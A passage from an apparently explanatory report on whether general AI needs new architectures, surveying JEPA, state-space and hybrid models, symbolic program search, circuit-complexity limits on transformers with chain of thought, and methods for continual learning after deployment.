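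In October 2026, Fu, Balestriero and colleagues at four universities introduced LeWAM, a model with only about 17 million parameters. They train it to predict both the next representation and a suitable action, then use its suggested actions as starting points for planning. Across ten simulated environments, LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5% of trials, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it averaged 46.2%, compared with LeWorldModel's 10.9%. It also produced about 32 times as many plans per second.

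LeWAM's encoder is a ResNet-18, a type of convolutional network that predates the transformer, and its predictor is a transformer variant. JEPA therefore doesn't prescribe a particular network. According to *LEON* (2026), which proposes a more physics-based predictor, transformers are usually used to predict how representations change. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes JEPA as a shift in self-supervised learning from "generative" to "predictive".

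Of the six levels, JEPA changes the training objective. Its robot versions also change the data, from text to video and movement, and add planning at answer time. If JEPA led to AGI, that would vindicate LeCun's criticism of next-token prediction, but the system might well still be a transformer.

JEPA also benefits from scale. Assran and colleagues found that enlarging the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points to its average score on six image and video tests, and that more data and longer training helped too. They also connected the encoder to a language model and got leading results among systems of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. JEPA can therefore supplement language models as well as compete with them.

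### Replacing attention with a running state

State-space models make a change that is clearly architectural. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new token with them. A state-space model instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. A determines how much of the old state is kept, B what the new input adds, and C what the model reads out. In the simplest case, h is a single number. If A is 0.9, an input keeps 90% of its strength after one step but only about 0.5% after fifty.

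Unlike older recurrent networks, a state-space model doesn't have to work through a sequence in order during training, because this recurrence is linear in h. Suppose one step turns h into a₁h + b₁ and the next multiplies the result by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they give

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Two neighbouring steps merge into one step of the same form, so a computer can merge many pairs at the same time, then merge the results, and so on. An LSTM puts its state through a nonlinear function at each step, which prevents this shortcut.

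With fixed A and B, the state fades at the same rate whether a token matters or not. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update "selective". Their model calculates B, C and a step size from the current token, and the step size also controls how much of the old state survives. In a simple special case, the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. At a filler word the model can set g_t near 0 and keep its state. At an important name it can set g_t near 1 and store the new information, though this overwrites the old.

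The memory saving can be very large. A transformer with 32 layers might store 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 17 gigabytes for a context of 131,000 tokens. A Mamba model of similar size, with 64 layers and 131,000 state numbers per layer, needs about 17 megabytes for a context of any length.

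### Why hybrids keep some attention

The price of a fixed state is weaker exact recall. Linear attention, a close relative of the state-space model, shows why. If we remove the softmax from attention, the output for a query q is the sum of every earlier value v_i multiplied by its match with the query, k_i · q. We can then rearrange the sum:

Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

The part in brackets is a single matrix, which the model can update by adding v_t k_tᵀ for each new token, so it no longer needs to keep the individual keys and values. But if two keys overlap, a query for one also retrieves some of the other's value. With keys of length 128, at most 128 can be free of overlap, so storing more than 128 arbitrary facts must cause some interference. Softmax attention keeps every item separate and can put nearly all its weight on one of them.

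Newer versions reduce the interference by erasing the old value under a key before writing a new one. This so-called delta rule resembles a small learning step, and related ideas have led to models that update weights in use. A recurrent state is also the basis of small reasoning models such as HRM (the Hierarchical Reasoning Model) and BDH (Dragon Hatchling). Erasing old values helps a model use its limited memory better, but the memory stays limited. (Its size is also not the only theoretical limit on what state-space models can compute.)

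*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer with pure Mamba models at NVIDIA, all with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to find one person's number in a phone book included in the prompt. The transformer did this almost perfectly when the phone book fit within the context length it was trained on. The pure Mamba models began to fail on much shorter phone books, but their wrong answers often shared digits with the right number, so they seemed to remember the list approximately.

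The same team built a hybrid that used attention in only 4 of its 56 layers, and it did better than the transformer on average across 12 standard tests. A few attention layers can look up exact details while the other layers efficiently carry the general sense of the text. The hybrid saves less memory than a model without attention, because each attention layer still stores keys and values for the whole context.

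### What open-weight models disclose

Companies that release a model's weights usually have to reveal its architecture too, unlike the makers of the leading closed models. In designs published up to early 2026, developers experimented a lot with attention, but no leading large open-weight model had abandoned it.

Some proposals keep attention in every layer but reduce the computation or memory it needs. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 compresses the stored keys and values, and a small scoring component then selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b limits attention in every second layer to the most recent 128 tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash does the same in five out of six layers.

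Others replace most of the attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear both use three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention, which cuts the stored keys and values by about three quarters. Kimi Linear has only 48 billion parameters, while Moonshot's main model at the time, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, used full attention in every layer.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved in the opposite direction. Its M1 model of 2025 had 456 billion parameters and used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. It returned to full attention for M2 later that year. The team said its hybrids had matched full attention on common benchmarks but, at larger scale, had shown clear weaknesses in reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It also found the software for linear attention less mature. One company's experience doesn't settle the question,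 and Alibaba chose a hybrid for a large model a few months later.

State-space models and hybrids change the architecture but keep the objective and most of the data the same, so they are a cleaner test of architecture than JEPA is. But they are promoted mainly for their efficiency. They would matter most for AGI if long contexts were the obstacle and if more efficient memory didn't weaken reasoning.

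### Searching for programs

Meeting Marcus's objection would require a larger departure, to a system that relies partly or entirely on explicit rules. A recent example is AlexNot, which Case and Danger published in 2026 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot has no neural network. For each ARC-AGI task, it searches for a short program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs, then runs that program on the test grid.

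AlexNot prefers programs that compress the examples. The general principle is to minimise

total cost = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

A program that lists every cell of every example output needs no corrections, but it is very long and can't predict the output for a new grid. "Reflect the grid from left to right" is short, and if it reproduces all the examples, it is probably the real rule. A program that gets all but a few cells right falls between these two, so the search has a partial solution to improve.

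The search is difficult because 50 basic operations can form more than 15 billion sequences of six. AlexNot therefore uses an evolutionary search, which varies and selects candidate programs over many rounds. The search is guided by hand-written pattern-matchers based on the basic notions that ARC-AGI assumes, such as movement and counting. People can read every step of the resulting program, and the system returns several candidate answers with different probabilities.

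AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks (13.33%) in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this score with those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest, but those entries were scored on the private set, so the comparison is only rough. AlexNot's score is also far below those of the best commercial models, such as the 77.1% that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

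Even so, 13.33% without any neural network is more than many people would have expected, and the cost is remarkable. The implications for general intelligence are less clear, because the designers chose the basic notions and wrote the pattern-matchers with this kind of puzzle in mind, which would be built-in knowledge under Chollet's definition. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the code and research. A variant for differential equations rediscovered known equations from sparse, noisy measurements, which suggests that the method is useful beyond grids, though people had to adapt it.

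AlexNot is fast enough to run alongside another system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the NVIDIA neural system that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. In 2025, NVARC scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard and 24.03% on the final private set. If the new score comes from the same tasks as the 2025 public score, the gain is about 4 percentage points.

Those points may show that symbolic search solves tasks NVARC misses, but combining two different systems often helps even when both are neural. A substitution test would measure whether replacing AlexNot with a second neural solver on the same hardware gives as large a gain. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic parts can contribute.

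On its own, AlexNot replaces the architecture, the learning rule and the procedure at answer time, and it needs no large training set. The ensemble leaves NVARC's network unchanged, and its novelty is in how it searches for and selects answers. The table compares these changes with those of the other two families.

| Proposal | Component replaced | Component kept | Largest scale in the tests above |
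|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA (V-JEPA 2) | Prediction of tokens or pixels | Transformer networks, gradient-based training | 1-billion-parameter encoder, over 1 million hours of video |
| Pure state-space model | Attention in every layer | Next-token prediction on text | 8 billion parameters |
| Hybrid with linear attention | Attention in most layers | Some full attention, next-token prediction | 456 billion parameters (MiniMax-M1) |
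| AlexNot alone | Neural network and its training | Hand-written basic notions, search | 240 contest tasks in under five minutes |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Reliance on neural answers alone | NVARC's neural network | ARC-AGI-2 contest |

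## Do mathematical limits on transformers rule out general intelligence?

A proof that transformers can't do something essential to intelligence might show that AGI needs a new architecture, whereas a more efficient design wouldn't. Theorists have proved that a transformer can solve only a limited class of problems if it has to answer immediately, but today's strongest models usually write out their reasoning first.

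### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) obtained the main result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. With k = 3, it outputs 1 for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen in sequence.

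TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for any input length. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but only polynomially, such as n² or n³. One simple procedure must also generate the circuit for every length.

The theorem assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that the numbers inside it have a length in bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to write down any position in the text. Within a layer, the model handles all positions at once by multiplying, comparing and averaging numbers, and a few levels of threshold gates can do each of these operations. If we replace every operation with its circuit, the total depth depends only on the number of layers, so anything the transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰.

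Real models use a fixed number of bits per number, which is an even tighter restriction. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), places such models in a smaller class called AC⁰, whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't even compute whether most of their inputs are 1.

TC⁰ contains many problems, including adding or multiplying a long list of numbers. To show that one-pass transformers can't do something, we need a problem outside TC⁰. The usual candidates come from NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

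So claims that a transformer can't solve a particular problem of this kind depend on the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that if someone trained a one-pass transformer on a problem thought to lie outside TC⁰, and it worked perfectly on cases harder than any in its training data, that would be a hint that the conjecture is false.

### Following five cups

The standard example is tracking five objects as they change places. Suppose cups A to E stand in a row and someone gives four instructions.

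| Instruction | Cups in positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Cup A ends in position 5. If the first two instructions were swapped, it would end in position 3. The problem is hard partly because order matters. By contrast, we can tell whether a light is on after many flips of a switch by counting the flips in any order and checking whether the total is even, which a shallow circuit can do in parallel. Order also matters with four objects, but that problem still breaks down into a few stages of counting. With five objects it doesn't, and nobody knows a constant-depth method for solving it.

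In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain that this problem is complete for NC¹, so a TC⁰ solution would make the two classes equal. They also show that it turns up in less artificial tasks. A program that repeatedly swaps the values of variables encodes it, and so does chess, where twelve moves can make two pieces trade places. The difficulty in chess depends on notation that gives only each move's starting and final squares, so that the reader has to remember which piece stands where.

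A person can do the cup task by following the instructions one at a time and remembering only the current row, which is one of just 120 possible rows. A parallel machine can instead combine each pair of neighbouring instructions into one rearrangement, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and each doubling adds another. A model with a fixed number of layers can complete only a limited number of rounds, so a long enough list of instructions will require more rounds than it can perform.

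It may take a long time to run out, though. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, describe a transformer that solves any problem of this type, where a machine with a fixed number of states reads an input of length n, using

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 instead because it leaves out the rounding. Making the model wider is far less effective, because at a fixed depth the width has to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

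Some of these constructions are less practical than they look. The method for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network can handle 128 points with 32 layers, but it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, which is more than two million tokens for 128 points.

### Writing the steps down

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that can read its own output, as the researchers who proved it acknowledged in 2022. A model with a chain of thought can write down the row of cups after every swap. For each new swap, it then only has to look up the latest row and the next instruction, which a few layers can do easily.

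How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out most of the following results for an idealised transformer.

| Written steps | For an input of 1,024 tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
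| Proportional to n | 1,024 | Every finite-state problem, including the five cups, but nothing that takes much longer than quadratic time |
| Polynomial, such as n² | About 1 million | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The proof of the results in the last three rows has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer uses its context as the tape. At each step it writes down the machine's state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to get that position, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there.

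Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result without letting the precision grow. They showed that T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. The table's limit for logarithmic lengths also comes from their work, because Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only a looser one. They then trained small transformers on tasks that included rearranging objects. The models succeeded with a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but needed many layers or failed altogether without one.

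This fits an experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning gained almost nothing. The dots let the model compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't carry results from one step to the next. In theory, too, a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens stays inside TC⁰.

Even with the results in the table, long reasoning requires a lot of computation. With ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a million written steps take about 500 billion comparisons per attention head in each layer. Context windows are also finite. The proofs use slightly modified attention and normalisation, although Kolaitis and Sengupta report a newer proof that covers standard softmax attention with an unlimited chain of thought.

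### Loops and outside memory

A looped transformer passes its internal vectors through the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. This is a form of latent reasoning, and for some problems it needs far fewer sequential steps than written reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped design handles 1,024 swap instructions by running a block of eight layers ten times and then nine final layers, for a total of 89 layer steps. A chain of thought that records every swap would need about a thousand passes through the whole model.

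More generally, looped transformers can do everything that deterministic chain of thought does in the same number of iterations, according to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). But the number of loops has to grow with the size of the problem, and logarithmic growth probably isn't enough for some polynomial-time problems, such as solving systems of linear equations.

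Looping is a small change of architecture because it reuses ordinary transformer layers. A critic who says that transformers lack sequential depth could count looping's success as support for new architectures, but it would be odd to call a looped transformer a replacement for the transformer.

External memory removes the limit in a different way. A harness can let the model save notes to a file and read them back later, so the length of the context no longer fixes the amount of working space. A Turing machine is itself a small fixed controller with unlimited memory, so a model that reliably follows simple rules can play the controller's part. If the harness also runs code, the model can solve the cup problem for a million swaps by writing a few lines of Python. (Whether the model, or only the whole system, would then deserve to be called intelligent is a separate question.)

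### Common state-space models share the limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two state-space models, Mamba and the earlier S4, are also in TC⁰, even though they update a state token by token, which might seem to make following the cups easy.

The reason is how they update the state. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and these factors give the same product in any order. A shallow circuit can compute a long product of this kind all at once. To follow the cups, the update must be able to mix the numbers in the state so that the result depends on the order of the updates.

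Gated DeltaNet, the basis of several recent hybrids, comes closer. It multiplies its memory by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is a key of length 1 and β controls how strongly the model overwrites what is stored there. Take two cups and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix is then

β = 1: [½ ½; ½ ½]  β = 2: [0 1; 1 0]

With β = 1, both entries become their average, and no later step can recover the originals. With β = 2, they trade places. The usual version keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can't make the swap this way. If β can go up to 2, a fixed-size model can in principle solve every finite-state problem, so the range of β can determine whether a hybrid gets past this limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopted the extended range and notes that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear did not.

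Like other models with a fixed-size state, the extended version is poor at exact recall. Under the standard assumptions, a model that combines it with attention can solve problems that neither can solve alone. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) gives the example of following a pointer through a series of updates and then looking up the item it points to in the earlier text. This is a theoretical argument for adding recurrent layers to a transformer, but not for preferring Mamba to attention.

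Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Judging by the extended Gated DeltaNet, it seems possible to escape them by giving up only a little parallelism. Its training can still run in parallel because neighbouring updates merge in pairs, though the number of merging rounds grows with log n.

### What training finds

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Training may fail to find them, or it may find weights that work only on inputs like those in the training data.

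For their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which are just as hard to track. For each model they recorded the furthest position at which it was still right at least 95% of the time. The best models of each depth followed the line

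layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

This is about 23 rearrangements with 6 layers and 310 with 24. Each doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. When the researchers instead kept the depth at 6 layers and made the model eight times wider, the fitted length rose only from about 9 to 30.

Training came close to what the theory allowed in this experiment, but it doesn't always. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also tested a task that TC⁰ circuits can solve, with the same number of possible rearrangements. Transformers and Mamba still needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a simple recurrent network needed only one. Either these models can represent less than TC⁰ allows, or training didn't find the solution.

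A harder test is length generalisation, where a model trained on short sequences has to handle longer ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench to test this, with sequences of up to 64,000 changes and four levels of difficulty. The table shows results for models with recurrent layers, which the researchers trained on the tasks, and for leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models, which they did not.

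| Kind of change | Example | Trained models with recurrent layers | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Generalise fully | Do well |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Generalise fully | Do well |
| Update from its own value | x = x + 5 | Generalise fully | Get much worse with length |
| Exchange | swap x and y | Generalise to a limited extent | Get much worse with length, to near zero on the hardest problems |

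Transformers trained on the same data did not generalise to longer sequences even at the easiest level, although weights that would do so exist in theory. At the hardest level, they failed to learn the task at the lengths they were trained on. Recurrence therefore has a practical as well as a theoretical advantage for this kind of task. Similarly, *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect state tracking beyond the training lengths for a new recurrent design with a nonlinear update.

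The StateBench results also show that an impossibility theorem may not hold on real computers. An earlier proof implied that Gated DeltaNet with β between 0 and 1 could not tell whether a string contains an even number of symbols, but such models succeeded at tasks of that difficulty in the experiments. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and the researchers proved that this rounding can make the task possible.

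### Failure on long puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

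The models solved small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The Apple team concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit, and some readers took this as evidence against the whole approach.

Critics replied that a long puzzle tests something besides reasoning. The score counted a solution as correct only if every move was correct. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would solve 5 disks with a probability of 0.99³¹, or 73%, but 8 disks only 8% of the time and 10 disks almost never. The score can therefore collapse suddenly even if the model gets no worse at choosing a move.

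In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen added that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. When he asked models for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they wrote a correct one.

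These objections explain the largest failures better than the smaller ones. The 255 moves needed for 8 disks fit easily within the limits. One model that could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could have memorised one. Most plausibly, the models had learned some procedures much better than others and could not carry out any of them reliably for long.

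Newer models have not fully overcome this, judging by the commercial models' results on StateBench, which requires no planning. If a model answers at once, the theorem leads us to expect failure on long sequences at the hardest level. If it writes out each change, it can succeed under the theorem, and failure comes from unreliable execution or too little room in the context window. At five tokens per change, 64,000 changes would fill 320,000 tokens, more than many context windows hold. A model that can run code doesn't need perfect execution or that much room.

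### Claims to have proved AGI impossible

To rule out AGI on transformers, a proof would have to show that general intelligence requires a specific ability that no system built around a transformer can have, even with written reasoning, memory and tools. The TC⁰ theorem covers only a single pass. People would also look limited under that restriction, since nobody can take in a thousand swaps at a glance and say where cup A is.

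Some recent papers make broader claims. Bakshi describes 23 constraints on general intelligence, at levels ranging from computation to law and economics, and argues that none of these levels reduces to another. He takes this idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that the laws of a science such as economics can't be restated as laws of physics. Bakshi infers that progress at one level won't by itself bring progress at the others.

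That inference is doubtful, because a single change can have effects at several levels even if each level needs its own vocabulary. Economics may not reduce to neuroscience, for example, but changes in our ancestors' brains still made trade possible. Bakshi also offers five predictions, each with a result that would refute it, so his argument is better understood as a research programme than as a proof.

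Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that AGI can't emerge from current neural networks at any scale, because they are "static function approximators" without genuine understanding. The argument draws partly on the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. But Searle allows the person's answers to be perfect, so his thought experiment can't show that a machine would fail to meet a definition of AGI based on performance.

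The premise about static functions is true of a frozen transformer in the narrow sense that the same context always gives the same probabilities for the next token. A computer's processor also has fixed circuits, but with memory it can run any program, and what it does depends on what it has stored. If a fixed component made intelligence impossible, that would also rule out any alternative that runs on an ordinary computer, yet Bui thinks some form of machine intelligence is possible.

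His argument that current networks can't restructure themselves is stronger. A model that saves notes can use them later, but it may not get better at learning or at recognising what matters. Finding out whether stored notes can substitute for changed weights requires experiments rather than theorems about circuits.

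## Does learning from experience after training need a new architecture?

A language model with frozen weights still has the same weights after answering a company's questions for a year. Critics such as Sutton and Tworek think this is an obstacle to general intelligence, because tools, jobs and people change after training ends, and training data can't cover every future situation. Zuzanna Stamirowska blames the architecture. She told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". She runs Pathway, the company behind the BDH models, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

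Frozen weights don't by themselves show that a new architecture is needed. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of agents that try to improve at business tasks, represents an agent's behaviour as P(y | C, θ), the probability of an output y given the context C and the weights θ. C includes any notes and instructions that the harness supplies. Changing either C or θ can change what the agent does, so frozen weights prevent learning only if the agent can't learn through changes to C. Even then, developers could let a transformer's weights change after training without replacing its architecture.

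### How much experience a person needs

A separate argument is that people learn from far less data than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by age ten. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. That is roughly 150,000 times as many. Estimates of what children hear vary several-fold, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

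Children also get information from their other senses. LeCun estimated that a child takes in about 6 × 10¹³ bytes through the optic nerve by the age of four, which is about the size of DeepSeek-V3's training text at four bytes per token. But much of what a child sees repeats from one moment to the next, and blind children are a counterexample here, just as they were to LeCun's argument.

Evolution may supply the rest. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 750 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights. That leaves little room for stored knowledge, but it could be enough to specify a very good way of learning. If so, the objection partly supports the critics, who want to build a better way of learning.

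Learning quickly and learning after deployment are separate abilities. A system that adjusted its weights every night could retain a great deal and still need thousands of examples for each new skill. ARC-AGI-1 tests only how quickly a system learns.

### Four ways to retain experience

The simplest way for a model to learn from experience after training is to keep everything in the context, where it can attend to any earlier word. But at the child's 20,000 words a day, a million-token context would fill up in about five weeks. The harness then has to drop or compact the history, and the method it uses can greatly affect a score on ARC-AGI-3.

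Notes or a database can outlast the context, and people can read and correct them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that explores an environment without an assigned task and writes down the techniques it discovers. When someone deletes a technique from the notes, Eko loses the skill.

Developers can also fine-tune the model later on what happened during use. This is the routine that Tworek complains about.

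The last way is to update weights, or a memory inside the model, while the system is working. The basic rule is the one that ordinary training uses:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η ∇ℓ(W_t; x_t)

Here W_t is the model's weights before the new input x_t, and ℓ is a loss that measures how badly they handle that input. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights in the opposite direction, with step size η.

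Researchers also use the term "continual learning" for changes outside a model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies it to agents that update their harness, their weights or both to do better on later tasks while preserving useful abilities.

### Memories that learn during use

Suppose that the memory is a single matrix W, which should return the value v when it receives the key k. With the loss ½‖Wk − v‖², the rule becomes

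W_(t+1) = W_t − η(W_t k − v)kᵀ = W_t(I − ηkkᵀ) + ηvkᵀ

If W already returns v, the error is zero and W does not change. Gated DeltaNet updates its state with the same matrix, I − ηkkᵀ, but writes β instead of η. So "a recurrent state" and "weights that learn during use" can describe the same computation. Continual learning depends on whether the result is kept after the conversation ends.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a small neural network as the memory instead of a single matrix. They treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, since an input that the memory handles badly produces a large update. But important information often follows a surprising moment without being surprising itself, so they let the surprise persist:

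S_t = a_t S_(t−1) − b_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = M_(t−1) + S_t

M is the memory's weights and S is the accumulated update. If a_t stays at 0.9, a surprise still has 59% of its original effect five tokens later. The model calculates a_t and b_t from the current input, so it can set a_t near zero when the subject changes. Another mechanism makes old contents decay. Titans still uses attention for a limited window of recent text, and it adds learned vectors that encode knowledge about the task and don't depend on the input.

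Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat transformers with the same context window and handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that these results are hard to check because the original paper came without code and did not specify several design choices.

One of the tests in the Titans paper hides a fact in a very long text and asks the model to find it. Adrian Kosowski, Pathway's chief scientific officer, argues that finding a planted fact doesn't test learning from one's own actions. A search program can do it without learning anything. To learn from its actions, a system has to choose what to try, work out which action caused the result, and behave differently next time.

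Test-time training applies the same kind of update more widely. In one version, a layer's internal state is itself a small model that takes a gradient step on incoming text, much as in Titans. In ARC competitions, systems instead train the model on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A system might hide one of three examples, train the model to produce it from the other two, and repeat this with rotated and recoloured copies. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Continual-ARC* that the strongest ARC-AGI-1 systems then discard these weight changes, so what they learn doesn't last.

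*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a more general scheme, which treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update frequency. In a standard language model, the context changes with every token and the weights never change after training. Nested Learning adds a "continuum memory system", made of blocks that update at intermediate rates. One block might update every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and a third every million, so the fast blocks adapt to the current conversation while the slow ones retain useful information for longer. The paper combines this system with a self-modifying version of Titans to form an architecture called Hope, and reports better continual learning and long-context reasoning.

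### Why new learning damages old learning

When a network trains on something new, it can lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The matrix memory shows how this happens. Let the memory be a row of two numbers, W = (1, 0), which returns 1 for the key (1, 0). Now teach it to return 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8), with η = 1. It currently returns 0.6, so the rule subtracts 0.6 times the key:

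W = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The memory now gives the right answer for the new key, but for the old one it returns 0.64 instead of 1. The two keys overlap, so updating the memory for the new key also changed its answer for the old one. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to lose some stored information to store more.

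*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in an assistant that has to remember facts about its users. The main test used eight users' dialogues from a benchmark in which each user has more than a hundred sessions. After each session, the system trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen 9-billion-parameter model.

The training method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the user's recent facts M in its prompt and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer y to a question q, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's:

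loss = Σ_i KL(P(· | q, M, y_<i) ‖ P_θ(· | q, y_<i))

KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. The student learns to answer as if the facts were in its context.

When the student from one session became the teacher for the next, errors accumulated and the memory collapsed late in the series. Keeping the original frozen model as the teacher prevented the collapse and added about 14 points of accuracy over the whole period. Fang and colleagues also tried replay, an older remedy for forgetting that mixes earlier examples into new training. Models trained with replay retained more old facts but gave much worse answers about facts that had changed, because the earlier examples kept teaching the outdated version.

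Even with the better teacher, the system's accuracy fell from 59.9% straight after the relevant session to 32.4% eighty sessions later. A system that retrieved written notes fell from 47.8% to 40.1%, and was more accurate than the first system beyond about twenty sessions. A third system, which kept the raw dialogue in context, started at 51.3% and collapsed within forty sessions as old conversations dropped out of the context window.

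Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 36.9% straight after the session, so earlier attempts to store facts in weights may have done poorly mainly because of how the models were trained. Self-distillation's advantage over keeping extracted facts in the context was 9.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model but only 1.2 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. Larger models may be better at using the facts in their context.

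### Are long contexts and notes enough?

Dario Amodei has suggested that long contexts may be enough for much of what people want from learning on the job. A model with a million-token context can take in days or weeks of experience without any change to its weights.

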